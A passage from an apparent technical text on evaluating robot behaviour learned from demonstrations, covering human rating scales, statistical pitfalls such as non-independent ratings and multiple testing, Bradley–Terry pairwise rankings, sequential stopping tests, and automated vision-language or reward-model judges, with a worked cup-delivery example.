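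The evaluator also needs a baseline, since a rating of 4 out of 7 means little by itself. Suppose people give a cloned policy a 4 and also rate a replay of the original demonstration. If the replay gets a 4 as well, the robot copied faithfully and the demonstrations need changing. If the replay gets a 6, the policy failed to learn something people care about. Comparing the policy with a hand-coded one that keeps a metre from the chair would show whether learning was worth the effort, and comparing it with an earlier version would show whether the latest training helped. The judges shouldn't know which of these they are rating.

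The demonstration may not be the best possible behaviour. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that physical limits make it hard for people to show what they want, especially when they have to coordinate several joints of a robot arm. People may rate a learned policy that averages out these wobbles higher than the replay of the demonstration.

### Appropriateness and similar judgements

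People can approve of one aspect of a robot's behaviour and object to another, so their answers to a general question about satisfaction are hard to interpret.

| Judgement | Question about the cup robot | How it can differ from appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Is the robot pleasant? | A charming robot can still come too close |
| Trust | Would you rely on it not to spill? | A robot that never spills can take a rude route |
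| Comfort | Did you feel at ease? | Someone used to robots may feel at ease on route A and still think it ill-mannered |
| Perceived competence | Is it good at its job? | Squeezing past a chair at speed takes skill |

*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) similarly divides socially compliant navigation among pedestrians into comfort, naturalness and sociability. Comfort depends largely on distance, and naturalness on smooth, human-like paths. Sociability includes conventions such as keeping to the right. A robot that moves smoothly and stays well away from people still does badly on sociability if it travels down the wrong side of a corridor.

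Researchers often use ready-made questionnaires, but the best-known ones only partly suit judging whether a robot's behaviour is appropriate. In Godspeed, people rate a robot between pairs of opposite words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly". The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, lists 24 Godspeed items, which cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), people rate how well 18 words, such as "reliable" and "awkward", fit the robot. These words cover warmth, competence and discomfort.

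Neither questionnaire asks whether the behaviour suited the occasion, and neither has a section on trust. Godspeed mostly measures what kind of thing the robot seems to be, which doesn't change between routes A and B. Its safety items might reflect how close the robot comes on route A, but the long detour on route C would at most lower its perceived intelligence score. On RoSAS, route A should raise the discomfort score. However, a robot that vacuums quietly and efficiently during a funeral could still score high on competence and low on discomfort.

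The database rates Godspeed at 23 out of 100 and RoSAS at 85. According to the database's page *Need a scale for your research*, the ratings are based on 13 criteria for developing and validating a scale, so Godspeed meets about three and RoSAS about eleven. The higher rating is a reason to prefer RoSAS for measuring warmth, competence or discomfort, but no scale in the database, including RoSAS, has appropriateness as its stated construct.

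The evaluator will therefore probably have to write some items. For the cup robot, they could ask people how far they agree that

- the robot behaved properly for this room;
- the robot kept a suitable distance from the person;
- the time it took was reasonable;
- a considerate person would have brought the drink in much the same way.

Answers to the second and third items may change in opposite directions, because a robot can improve its distance by taking longer. The evaluator should look at the answers to each item separately before adding them together.

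### Rating actions in a living room

The largest body of direct evidence on appropriateness comes from pictures. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) generated 1,000 scenes of a robot in a simulated living room. They varied the number of people, their positions and the direction they faced, and whether there were children, animals or music. The robot's possible actions included vacuuming, carrying drinks, moving furniture and starting a conversation. For most actions, the picture showed either a circle in which the robot would work or an arrow along which it would move, which gave 16 actions in all.

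Fifteen people rated each scene from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate) and explained their ratings in their own words. To catch careless raters, the researchers also asked whether the picture contained a child or an animal. People found vacuuming and carrying large objects less appropriate when the robot was very close to someone, but they rated starting a conversation higher when the robot was close and facing the group. The right distance depends on what the robot is doing, so a single penalty for closeness would be wrong for some of these actions.

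The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from 29 features of the scene. Its typical error for carrying drinks was about 0.4 to 0.45 points on the five-point scale. A model like this could screen a robot's plans before people see them. But the pictures are still, so neither the raters nor the model can distinguish a robot that moves smoothly past the chair from one that lurches. The ratings concern whether a robot should carry a drink through that part of the room, but evaluating a learned policy also requires knowing how it carries the drink.

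### Rating robots that learned from demonstrations

In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) had people judge motion that came directly from demonstrations. In Bristol, 22 people steered a simulated arm with a stylus to trace the upper- and lower-case letters of the alphabet. The researchers removed faulty recordings, and this left 3,142 recordings of position, force and timing. A statistical model combined them into one typical movement for each of the 52 characters. In Paris, 21 other people, who did not know where the movements came from, watched the simulated arm write. They placed each character on a continuous scale from the original font to human writing.

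The average rating was 71.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 81 per cent of ratings were above the midpoint. The robot also resembled the demonstrators in path length and writing time. Its paths averaged 63.9 millimetres, compared with 65.3 for people, and its writing times averaged 2.70 seconds, compared with 2.80. Kenan and colleagues do not report a letter-by-letter comparison of these measurements with the ratings, so it is unclear whether either could substitute for the other.

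It is also hard to tell how good a score of 71.5 is. It is 0.95 standard deviations above the midpoint, using the spread of the individual ratings, but that doesn't show how the robot compares with an alternative. The study had no control condition with a pre-programmed movement, as Kenan and colleagues acknowledge, and no replay of a real demonstration. The demonstrators had traced the font, so even a perfect recording of a person might not have scored near 100. Human-likeness also differs from appropriateness. A robot that copied a demonstrator's dash along route A would be very human-like, but people might still consider it inappropriate.

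*BlenDAgger* (2026) asked people about a robot that was still learning. It compared HG-DAgger, an existing method for a person to correct an imitation policy while the robot is running, with a new method that blends the person's commands with the robot's. The 14 participants had almost no experience of controlling robot arms. After each of four sets of trials, they rated whether they knew when the robot needed correcting, how willing they were to intervene, whether the robot helped, and how smooth it seemed. These questions are useful for choosing a teaching method, but a robot that is easy to correct may still behave badly without correction.

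The robot in *ExpressMM* used π0.5, a general-purpose policy trained partly on recorded robot demonstrations. GPT-5.2, a model that handles both language and images, planned the robot's actions. The students responded to 19 statements on a five-point scale. The table gives the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) for some of these statements.

| Statement | Median | Interquartile range |
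|---|---|---|
| The robot's spoken responses felt socially appropriate | 4 | 0 |
| It used its non-verbal behaviours appropriately | 3 | 2 |
| Its actions were easy to understand | 4 | 1 |
| I would feel comfortable working near it | 3 | 1 |
| It appeared safe during the interaction | 3 | 1 |

The students were more favourable about what the robot said than about how it moved. The median of 4 for the questionnaire's section on expressiveness and appropriateness doesn't show this difference. Comfort and safety got neutral ratings, so the paper's conclusion that participants perceived the robot as safe to interact with seems too strong. This study had no comparison robot either, so it can't show how much of the result was due to the learned policy.

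Two of the other statements were negative: that the student would not trust the robot to hold objects safely, and that the robot did not behave predictably. Both had a median of 4. Pashangpour and colleagues interpret the first 4 as a reservation about trust and the second as a sign that the robot was predictable. Unless they scored the two statements in opposite directions, one of these interpretations must be wrong. A table of results should therefore show whether the researchers reversed the scores of negative statements.

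### From answers to a result

A Likert item is a single statement with a row of possible answers, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale, in the strict sense, is a set of such items about the same attitude, whose scores the researcher adds together. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers from the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction between 2016 and 2019 that used this kind of questionnaire. Only three applied proper statistical tests to properly designed scales.

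| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not check or report the assumptions of a statistical test | 56% |
| Designed the scale badly or left its design unclear, for example with too few items or no measure of reliability | 37% |
| Gave the mean and standard deviation of a single item | 31% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Used tests such as the t-test on single items without considering skew | 21% |
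| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for this | 11% |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. Calling an item a scale misleads readers but changes no result, and a test's result may be correct even if nobody checked its assumptions. Schrum and colleagues say that their analysis refutes none of the papers' conclusions. The error in the last row is more worrying, because when they applied a correction to those papers, an average of 40 per cent of the reported results stopped being significant.

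For a complex attitude, Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items, each with five to nine possible answers. Errors in single answers tend to average out over several items. The evaluator then has to check that the items belong together, which researchers usually do with Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary equally, this is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Researchers typically accept values of 0.7 or more.

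Alpha rises with the number of items, so a high value doesn't prove that the items measure one thing. In *BlenDAgger*, the three items on whether the robot helped had an alpha of 0.48, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.24 between items. The seven items on expressiveness and appropriateness in *ExpressMM* had a much higher alpha of 0.71, but this corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.26. Those seven include whether the robot was expressive, looked attentive and behaved appropriately, and a robot could easily have one of these qualities without the others. Factor analysis, which looks for separate groups among the items, is a better test of whether adding their scores together makes sense.

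Alpha also doesn't necessarily show that people agree. Tjomsland and colleagues report values of 0.885 and 0.851 for their living-room ratings and interpret them as good agreement. If they treated the 15 raters of a scene as the items, an average correlation of only 0.34 between pairs of raters would be enough to produce the higher value. If they treated the robot's actions as the items, that value could just mean that people who rated one action highly tended to rate the others highly too.

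#### Counting people instead of ratings

Kenan and colleagues collected 1,092 ratings, but from only 21 people, whose personal averages ranged from 50 to 96. Ratings from one person resemble each other, so they don't provide as much information as ratings from different people. If N people each rate m runs, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_p²/N + σ_r²/(N·m)),

where σ_p is the spread between people and σ_r is the spread of one person's ratings around their own average. Showing everyone more runs reduces only the second term.

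Treating the 1,092 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 points. Judging by their range, the 21 personal averages have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which gives a standard error of 12/√21, or about 2.6 points, roughly four times as large. The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings and analyse those averages. When people have rated different numbers of runs, a mixed-effects model can account for both the variation between people and the variation within each person's ratings.

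Confusing ratings with people can also exaggerate the size of a dataset. *GRACE* (2024) describes MannersDB+, a three-robot successor to the living-room dataset, as the work of 9,238 annotators. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,238 annotations from 444 annotators, about 21 each.

#### Order and repeated tests

When people rate several routes, they compare each one with those they have already seen. Suppose that people who see A first rate B 1.5 points higher than A, while people who see B first rate B only 0.5 points higher. If going second helps either route equally, B is better by 1 point, and going second adds half a point. An evaluator who always showed A first would have reported a difference of 1.5 points. Evaluators usually guard against this by showing each order to half of the people, as *BlenDAgger* did with its two correction methods, or by shuffling the runs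 for each person.

When each person rates both routes, the evaluator can subtract one rating from the other, which removes the effect of how generously that person tends to rate. The effect size to report is then the average difference, with its confidence interval. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences makes it easier to compare with other studies.

Testing every item separately makes false discoveries more likely. An evaluator who compared two identical robots on 19 independent statements, each at the 5 per cent level, would have a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference. The evaluator should name the main measure in advance or correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, giving 0.26 per cent here.

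### Signs that the ratings are misleading

People may react to a robot's novelty as much as to its behaviour. Tjomsland and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people at first wanted a robot to stay as far away as an acquaintance would, and were comfortable with it coming closer only after they had interacted with it. The first week's ratings of route A might therefore be too harsh, while a robot that entertains people at first might get worse ratings later.

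*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) looked for changes over a shorter time. Volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rated their comfort over five consecutive trials. The average rating stayed flat, which suggests that a few minutes of practice made little difference, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of living with a robot for a month. An evaluator should repeat the ratings after days or weeks and check whether the ranking of the policies changes.

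According to that study, its ratings are also likely to be too positive because the participants were volunteers. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots similarly give more reward than punishment. The risk is probably greater when researchers show their own robot to a class, as in *ExpressMM*. People also tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60 per cent of participants agreed with a statement and 60 per cent agreed with its negation.

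Having people rate a deliberately poor robot is a useful check on high ratings. If a robot that brushes against the chair gets 5 out of 7, a 6 for route B is not very impressive. Negatively worded statements can also reveal automatic agreement, but they confuse some people, and Schrum and colleagues found no consensus on whether to include them.

Ratings may also reflect whether the task succeeded. Kenan and colleagues asked people to judge the arm's movement and the finished letter together, so a neat letter could raise the score of a stiff movement. In the cup example, the evaluator could show some people route B ending in a clean delivery and others the same run ending in a spill. If the spill lowers ratings of the robot's distance from the chair, people are not judging distance separately from the outcome. Stopping the video before the delivery would prevent this. The *SocNav1* instructions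 also tried to prevent it by telling raters to ignore the robot's intelligence and performance.

Small samples make the average uncertain, and they can also miss people whose preferences differ from the majority's. If one person in ten wants the opposite of everyone else, a random sample of 14 people has a 23 per cent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 23 has a 9 per cent chance. Most samples aren't random. The *ExpressMM* raters were 21 men and two women from one engineering course, all in their twenties. In the hallway study, 20 of the 32 participants were already familiar with mobile robots. Someone who walks slowly or can't easily move out of the way may have very different views on route A, and recruiting more engineering students would not reveal them.

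An evaluator can compare ratings with objective measures by recording distance, time and smoothness for the same runs. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), which was designed to make this comparison, seventy people from Italy, Spain and France rated real robot runs on qualities such as unobtrusiveness, friendliness and smoothness. The researchers dropped unobtrusiveness from one scenario, in which a curious person approached the robot, because keeping out of the way was no longer relevant. Similarly, when ratings and measurements disagree, the measurement may not suit the situation, so the ratings aren't necessarily wrong.

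### An average that hides two groups

People can also disagree about what they want. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot for residential buildings with 42 participants. The robot used long-range sensing to respond to people earlier than usual. When participants met the robot head-on, they significantly preferred this to ordinary short-range avoidance. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't sense them early, long-range sensing did not clearly improve their impression. Contrary to the robot's design, some participants preferred it to keep moving smoothly while they made way for it.

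Suppose eight people each sit in the chair and rate all three cup routes for appropriateness from 1 to 7. Four mainly want their drink, like someone with w = 0.5, and the other four want the robot to keep away, like someone with w = 8.

| Route | Ratings, people who want speed | Ratings, people who want distance | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
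| B | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Routes A and C have the same mean rating, so a test comparing their means would find no difference, even though everyone in the study rates one of them at least four points above the other. Route B has the highest mean, but nobody rates it above 5. If the robot could find out which group each person belonged to and choose A or C accordingly, the average rating would be 6.5.

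The split also hides how ratings relate to distance. Across the three routes, the mean rating correlates only weakly with the number of close seconds (−0.28), but the correlation is 0.92 for the people who want speed and −0.99 for the people who want distance. The positive correlation doesn't show that the first group enjoys closeness, because the close route is also the fast one.

A large standard deviation may mean that people prefer different routes, but it can also arise because some people give lower ratings overall. If one person rates the routes 5, 7 and 4 and another rates them 2, 4 and 1, they differ by three points on every route but still prefer the same one. A real split is more likely if people rank the routes in different orders. The evaluator should plot a line for each person across the routes, read the comments, and then check any apparent groups on new people, because with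 only eight people and several ways of dividing them, such groups can easily appear by chance.

Ozbey and colleagues looked for such differences in MannersDB+ by predicting each person's ratings. A model that knew only the scene reached a correlation of about 0.30 with the actual ratings. Their own models also learned something about each rater, and reached 0.53 to 0.57. In simplified form, they predict

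rating = overall average + scene + rater's generosity + (rater's tastes × features of the scene and action).

The improvement shows that the disagreement isn't just random noise. However, it combines the effects of how generously people rate and which actions they prefer, along with those of extra terms the models learned for each scene. Only people's preferences should change what the robot does, since someone who gives every action an extra point still prefers the same action.

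On SocNav1, which had 12 raters, knowing who gave the rating raised the correlation only from about 0.9 to between 0.92 and 0.94. This doesn't establish that people agree about how a robot should move, because the raters had already been told that a robot disturbs people more the closer it gets, and that a collision should score zero. Their ratings can't show how many of them would have chosen these rules themselves.

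Researchers often remove these differences before training. *Mind the Context* (2026), which combines home scenes from MannersDB+ with office scenes, averages all the ratings of an image into one "ground-truth" score for each action. MannersDB+ has only about three raters per scene, so the same action in the same room can get very different scores depending on who rates it. If three people from the two cup groups rated route A, and each was equally likely to come from either group, all three would come from the same group a quarter of the time. The average would then be about 6.5 or 1.5. Otherwise it would be about 4.8 or 3.2.

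## Ranking policies by side-by-side comparison

Asking people to choose between two runs prevents differences in how generously they rate robots from affecting the results. But their choice doesn't show whether either robot behaved well, a limitation shared by the held-out choices used to test a learned reward.

### Running a blind comparison

To compare two cup robots, an evaluator would

1. put the chair, the cup and any obstacles in the same places for both runs;
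2. run the two policies in random order, without telling the judge which is which;
3. ask the judge which run they preferred, or whether it was a tie;
4. ask them to write down why.

Matching the starting conditions prevents one policy from winning because its room was easier, and hiding the policies' identities prevents people from favouring the one they expect to be better. Written reasons help explain the choices, as they did for the 11 per cent of RoboArena pairs in which the preference did not match the progress score.

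On real hardware, an evaluator can match the starting conditions only approximately. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched them exactly by working in simulation. Its software takes a frame from a recorded robot demonstration, rebuilds the objects as three-dimensional models and fills in the background behind them. Six general-purpose policies attempted the same instructions in 70 of these scenes. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site watched two videos side by side, described what each robot had done, and chose the better one or called a tie. They made 8,749 comparisons and preferred π0 and X-VLA more often than the other four policies.

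Jangir and colleagues found that requiring a written justification made the judgements more accurate, but they give no figures for the improvement. It is also unclear what accuracy would mean for a pair on which careful people disagree. Writing a reason may even lead people to give more weight to differences that are easy to describe, such as a dropped object, than to a vague sense that the robot came too close.

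The workers first had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight of ten clear-cut pairs correctly. Someone guessing would pass only about 5 per cent of the time, so the quiz is a good way to exclude people who aren't paying attention. But if a quiz for the cup robot's judges counted B over A as correct, it would also wrongly exclude anyone who wants their drink quickly.

The ranking is mostly untested on real robots. Jangir and colleagues recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three of the policies on it both in simulation and on a real robot. Two succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. The ranking also depends on the choice of scenes. In scenes built from a different dataset, X-VLA scored zero on an automated measure of progress, while RoboVLM, one of the four less preferred policies, scored 19 per cent.

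### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns a set of choices into a ranking. It gives each policy a positive score θ and assumes that people prefer policy i to policy j with probability

P(i over j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

Taking logarithms gives

log[P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = log θᵢ − log θⱼ.

The left side is the log-odds of the preference. This is the same formula that predicts choices from learned rewards, except that it uses one score for the whole policy instead of the return of a single run. The evaluator computes the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the differences between the log scores matter, so the evaluator can fix one at zero.

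Suppose two policies each deliver the cup in 80 of 100 runs, and people prefer the first in 70 of 100 independent pairs. The success rates are identical, but the log-odds of preferring the first policy are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the preference share is about 60 to 78 per cent, so this result would be unlikely if people were evenly split between the policies.

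People probably prefer the first policy in more than 70 per cent of pairs when both robots do equally well at the task. If the failures were independent, about 64 of the 100 pairs would contain two successes, four would contain two failures, and 32 would contain one of each. If people always chose the robot that delivered the cup, each policy would win 16 of those 32 pairs, and the first policy would have won 54 of the other 68, or 79 per cent. An evaluator who wants to know which robot's manner people prefer should report the pairs with equal outcomes separately.

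With more than two policies, the model can predict the result of a pairing that nobody has judged. If people prefer the first policy to the second 70 per cent of the time, and the second to a third 60 per cent of the time, the log-odds add up to 1.25, so people should prefer the first to the third 78 per cent of the time.

This additivity can fail when people want different things. Suppose that 60 per cent of people want speed and prefer route A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent want distance and rank the routes in the opposite order. Each pairing then splits 60 to 40. Given the results for A against B and B against C, the model predicts that A beats C 69 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60 per cent. Comparing predicted and observed shares for each pairing can reveal this problem. If the groups are the same size, however, every pairing splits evenly, and the model fits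 perfectly by giving all three routes the same score. The evaluator can then detect the groups only by checking whether the same people keep choosing the same kind of route.

A ranking should also report the share of ties. Jangir and colleagues recorded ties but left them out when fitting the model. If people call 80 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest 14 to 6, the preference share among the remaining pairs is again 70 per cent, even though people had no preference in most pairs. The interval for 14 out of 20 is much wider, at about 48 to 85 per cent.

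### How many comparisons

A study has 80 per cent power if it has an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant preference when one exists. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent pairs it needs is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where p is the true preference share.

| True preference share | Independent pairs needed |
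|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These figures count only pairs in which people state a preference, so an evaluator who expects ties has to collect more. They are also based on independent choices, but one person's choices are no more independent than their ratings. If each person judges m pairs and the correlation between their choices is ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many comparisons. With ten pairs per person, detecting a 65 per cent preference takes about 162 comparisons instead of 85 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 315 if it is 0.3.

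Reusing videos has a similar effect. If each policy in *RobotArena ∞* ran once per scene, there were only 1,050 different pairs of videos, and people judged each pair about eight times. Each video would then appear in about 40 comparisons, and one chance mistake by the robot could affect them all. The formula Jangir and colleagues use for their confidence intervals treats every comparison as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals show.

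### Stopping early

If people clearly prefer one robot, collecting all 85 pairs wastes time, but stopping as soon as the result becomes significant makes false discoveries more likely. If two robots are equally liked, an evaluator who checks after every ten pairs, up to 100, will find a significant difference about 15 per cent of the time, compared with at most 5 per cent for a single test.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that evaluators can check after every trial. Each trial gives the old policy a score r₀ and the new policy a score r₁, both between 0 and 1. The test keeps a running total X, which starts at 1, and after each trial multiplies it by

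1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).

The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5 per cent.

X is like the money of a gambler who bets a share ξ of it on the new policy in every trial. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the game is at best fair, and the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting amount by 20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks the results. The share ξ can change from trial to trial, as long as it depends only on earlier results. N-SCORE uses those results to estimate the ξ that will make X grow fastest.

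Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing data from five simulated and five real-robot tasks. For each task, they tested whether a policy with broad prior training did better than one trained on that task alone. The table shows the total number of runs needed with STEP, an earlier sequential test that works only with success and failure (middle column), and with N-SCORE using partial credit for completed steps (last column).

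| | Fixed number of runs | Early stopping, success only | Early stopping, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE needed 70 per cent fewer runs than STEP in simulation and 43 per cent fewer on real robots. Most of this improvement seems to come from finer scores that give partial credit, because WSR, an older general-purpose test, needed about as many runs as N-SCORE when it used the same scores (604 and 260). N-SCORE had a clearer advantage over WSR on progress scores from RoboArena, where it separated four policies in 1,419 runs. WSR used 1,881 runs and still couldn't separate two of them.

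These experiments used success, progress and reward rather than people's choices, but the method accepts any score between 0 and 1. An evaluator could score the preferred run 1 and the other 0. A tie would score 0.5 for both and leave X unchanged. With ξ fixed at 0.3, each win for the new policy multiplies X by 1.3 and each loss multiplies it by 0.7. If people prefer the new cup robot in seven of every ten pairs, X is about 21 after 40 pairs, and the evaluator can stop. An evaluator who doesn't know which robot people will prefer can run one test in each direction with a threshold of 40, which takes about 50 pairs at the same preference rate.

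The guarantee requires independent trials, so ten choices by one person can't count as ten trials. One solution is to treat each person as a single trial. Somebody who prefers the new robot in seven pairs out of ten would give it a score of 0.7 and the old one 0.3. Each person should also see fresh runs, to keep the trials independent.

When a test stops early, the preference share it reports tends to be too high, because a lucky streak makes the test stop sooner. If the test hasn't stopped by the time the budget runs out, this doesn't show that people like the two robots equally. On two of the ten tasks, N-SCORE reached no decision even with partial credit.

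### Asking about more than one quality

When a person chooses the better of two robot runs, that single choice combines everything they noticed. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot serving toast. In one run it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to decide which run is better overall, and their answers are noisy.

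Torne and colleagues instead ask which run is better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness and damage. They train one reward model on all the answers, applying the Bradley–Terry formula separately to each axis. The model takes the axis name as text, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. The policy then learns from recorded runs labelled with their scores on every axis, and at test time the user asks for high scores on the axes that matter.

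The table gives success rates, in per cent, on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 runs per method.

| Training method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Copying demonstrations and successful runs | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference, similar number of labels | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
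| Preferences on several axes | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The improvement in success rate over the next best method is 38 percentage points. Part of this comes from the design of the comparison, because the cube task requires the robot to use whichever bowl the user chooses at test time, and the other policies had no way to receive that choice. Without this task, the average improvement is still 33 points. These results are good evidence that answers on several axes help a robot learn, but they don't come from a new preference test, so they don't show how often people would prefer the resulting policy to the others.

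Torne and colleagues fixed the axes in advance for every task except the toast, although the method's name suggests that people choose their own. In the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs and used 41 different labels. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall choice, because people could answer several questions after watching one pair. But at about five judgements per pair, each pair took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would with a single overall choice. If the aim is to detect an overall preference between two policies, that extra time may be better spent on new pairs.

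Questions about separate axes are most useful for explaining a preference. In the cup example, nearly everyone will say that A was faster and B kept a better distance. Someone with w = 0.5 and someone with w = 8 would agree on both points but choose different routes, so their disagreement must come from how much they care about each. Without the overall choice, the evaluator would know how the routes differ but not which one anybody wants. There is also little point in asking people about speed if a stopwatch can measure it.

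People's concerns change as robots improve. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the first comparisons were mostly about the quality of the folds, and later ones were more about wrinkles and alignment. This helps training because the feedback is about whatever the robot currently does badly, but an evaluator who wants to compare this year's robot with last year's should keep some questions the same.

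### Replacing people with automated judges

Watching videos takes time, so several research groups have tried to automate the comparison. Whether an automated judge can replace people depends on which human judgements it reproduces. A judge that reliably recognises success may be no better than chance at predicting which of two routes people prefer.

Jangir and colleagues gave the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the video frames and the simulator positions of the robot and objects, and asked it to score progress. Its scores correlated with human progress scores for the same runs, and its ranking of the six policies exactly matched the ranking from human preferences. This is encouraging, but progress and preference were likely to agree because the policies differed in how well they could do the tasks. The result doesn't show that the model could match human preferences among policies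 that all complete the task.

*R2S-Eval* uses a vision-language model to choose between two videos instead of scoring progress. The model first describes each video under four headings: smoothness, continuity, task success and control of force. It is then given the two descriptions, without the videos, and must choose one. The researchers tested eight such models on two sets of videos. One set came from LIBERO, a standard simulation benchmark, and the other from a simulator they had matched to their own robot. For each set, three people judged 200 pairs, and their majority choice served as the reference.

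The models agreed with human preferences on an average of 82.9 per cent of the LIBERO pairs and about 91 per cent of the others. The LIBERO figure is not far below the 86 per cent or so at which two of the annotators agreed with each other. However, a third of the LIBERO pairs contained one success and one failure, which should be easy to judge. If the models got all of those right, they agreed with people on only about 74 per cent of the remaining LIBERO pairs.

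The annotators also had to use the models' four criteria, so the test shows that the models can apply those criteria, but not that people would have chosen them. None of the four mentions the comfort of somebody nearby. The instructions tell the model to focus on the robot rather than the background unless the background is relevant to the task, and a seated person might well count as background. A smooth run along route A could then beat a slightly hesitant run along route B every time.

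The researchers checked the final ranking of policies only against success rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 on LIBERO and 0.96 for the matched simulator. If the judge is meant to find differences that success rates miss, a high correlation is only partly reassuring, and a perfect one would mean that the judge had added no information to the ranking.

Automated judges can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. *R2S-Eval* uses up to 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, which produces confidence intervals less than two points wide on a scale where the six policies' scores add up to 100. These intervals account for chance in the sample of comparisons but not for the choice of judge. X-VLA scored 25.5 when one version of the Qwen model was the judge and 34.5 when a larger version was, which changed which policy came first. Reversing the order of the two descriptions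 also changed the judge's choice in 8.5 per cent of cases, so the researchers randomised the order.

Some errors by a judge are fairly harmless. If it agrees with people on 83 per cent of pairs and its mistakes are random, a true preference of 70 per cent will appear as

0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.63.

When mistakes in the comparisons favour neither policy, the right policy still wins, though by a smaller margin. But if the mistakes all favour robots that come close to people, the wrong policy may win, and more comparisons will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

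Learned reward models are a third kind of judge. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million runs from 21 types of robot. Given two videos and an instruction, it predicts which robot did the task better, and it also estimates progress and success. Despite the word "preference" in its training objective, the model needs no new human choices. Liang and colleagues generate the labels in three ways:

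- A successful run, or one with more progress, beats a failed run or one with less.
- A run that matches the instruction beats a run of a different task.
- A video playing forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards.

None of these rules can rank routes A, B and C, because all three deliver the cup. The model also receives exactly eight frames from each video, so that it can't use a run's length as a sign of quality. That is sensible for judging success, but it hides much of the difference between a 6-second delivery and a 14-second one. Liang and colleagues report a 32 per cent relative improvement in distinguishing successful runs from poorer ones, and robots trained or monitored with such a model may well succeed more often. Neither result would show agreement with people's choices between two successful runs.

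Such a model's scores are easy to misinterpret. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and sorts some of them by what their scores are claimed to measure. The only learned model it lists under human preference is by Liang and colleagues, but that model's labels come from outcomes, instructions and edited videos.

Wan and colleagues conclude that judges that are cheaper and quicker to consult are less credible. Human judgements are closest to what the task was meant to achieve but cost the most, while signals from inside the robot's own policy cost almost nothing but relate to the task only indirectly. The survey identifies three ways researchers validate a judge: they check whether it agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained with it performs, and how it behaves when a policy exploits its errors. Agreement with human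 labels is the most direct check for an evaluator interested in preferences, provided the labels record choices and not just success. The trained policy's performance is usually another measure of success.

A practical compromise is to have the automated judge compare all the pairs and people compare a random sample of them. Suppose the judge picks the new cup robot in 60 per cent of 2,000 pairs. People who have sat in the chair compare 100 of those pairs and pick the new robot in 70, while the judge picks it in 58 of the same 100. The judge appears to understate people's preference by 12 percentage points, so a corrected estimate is 72 per cent. The estimate's precision depends mainly on the 100 human comparisons, and the correction applies only to the kinds of robot and room in the sample.
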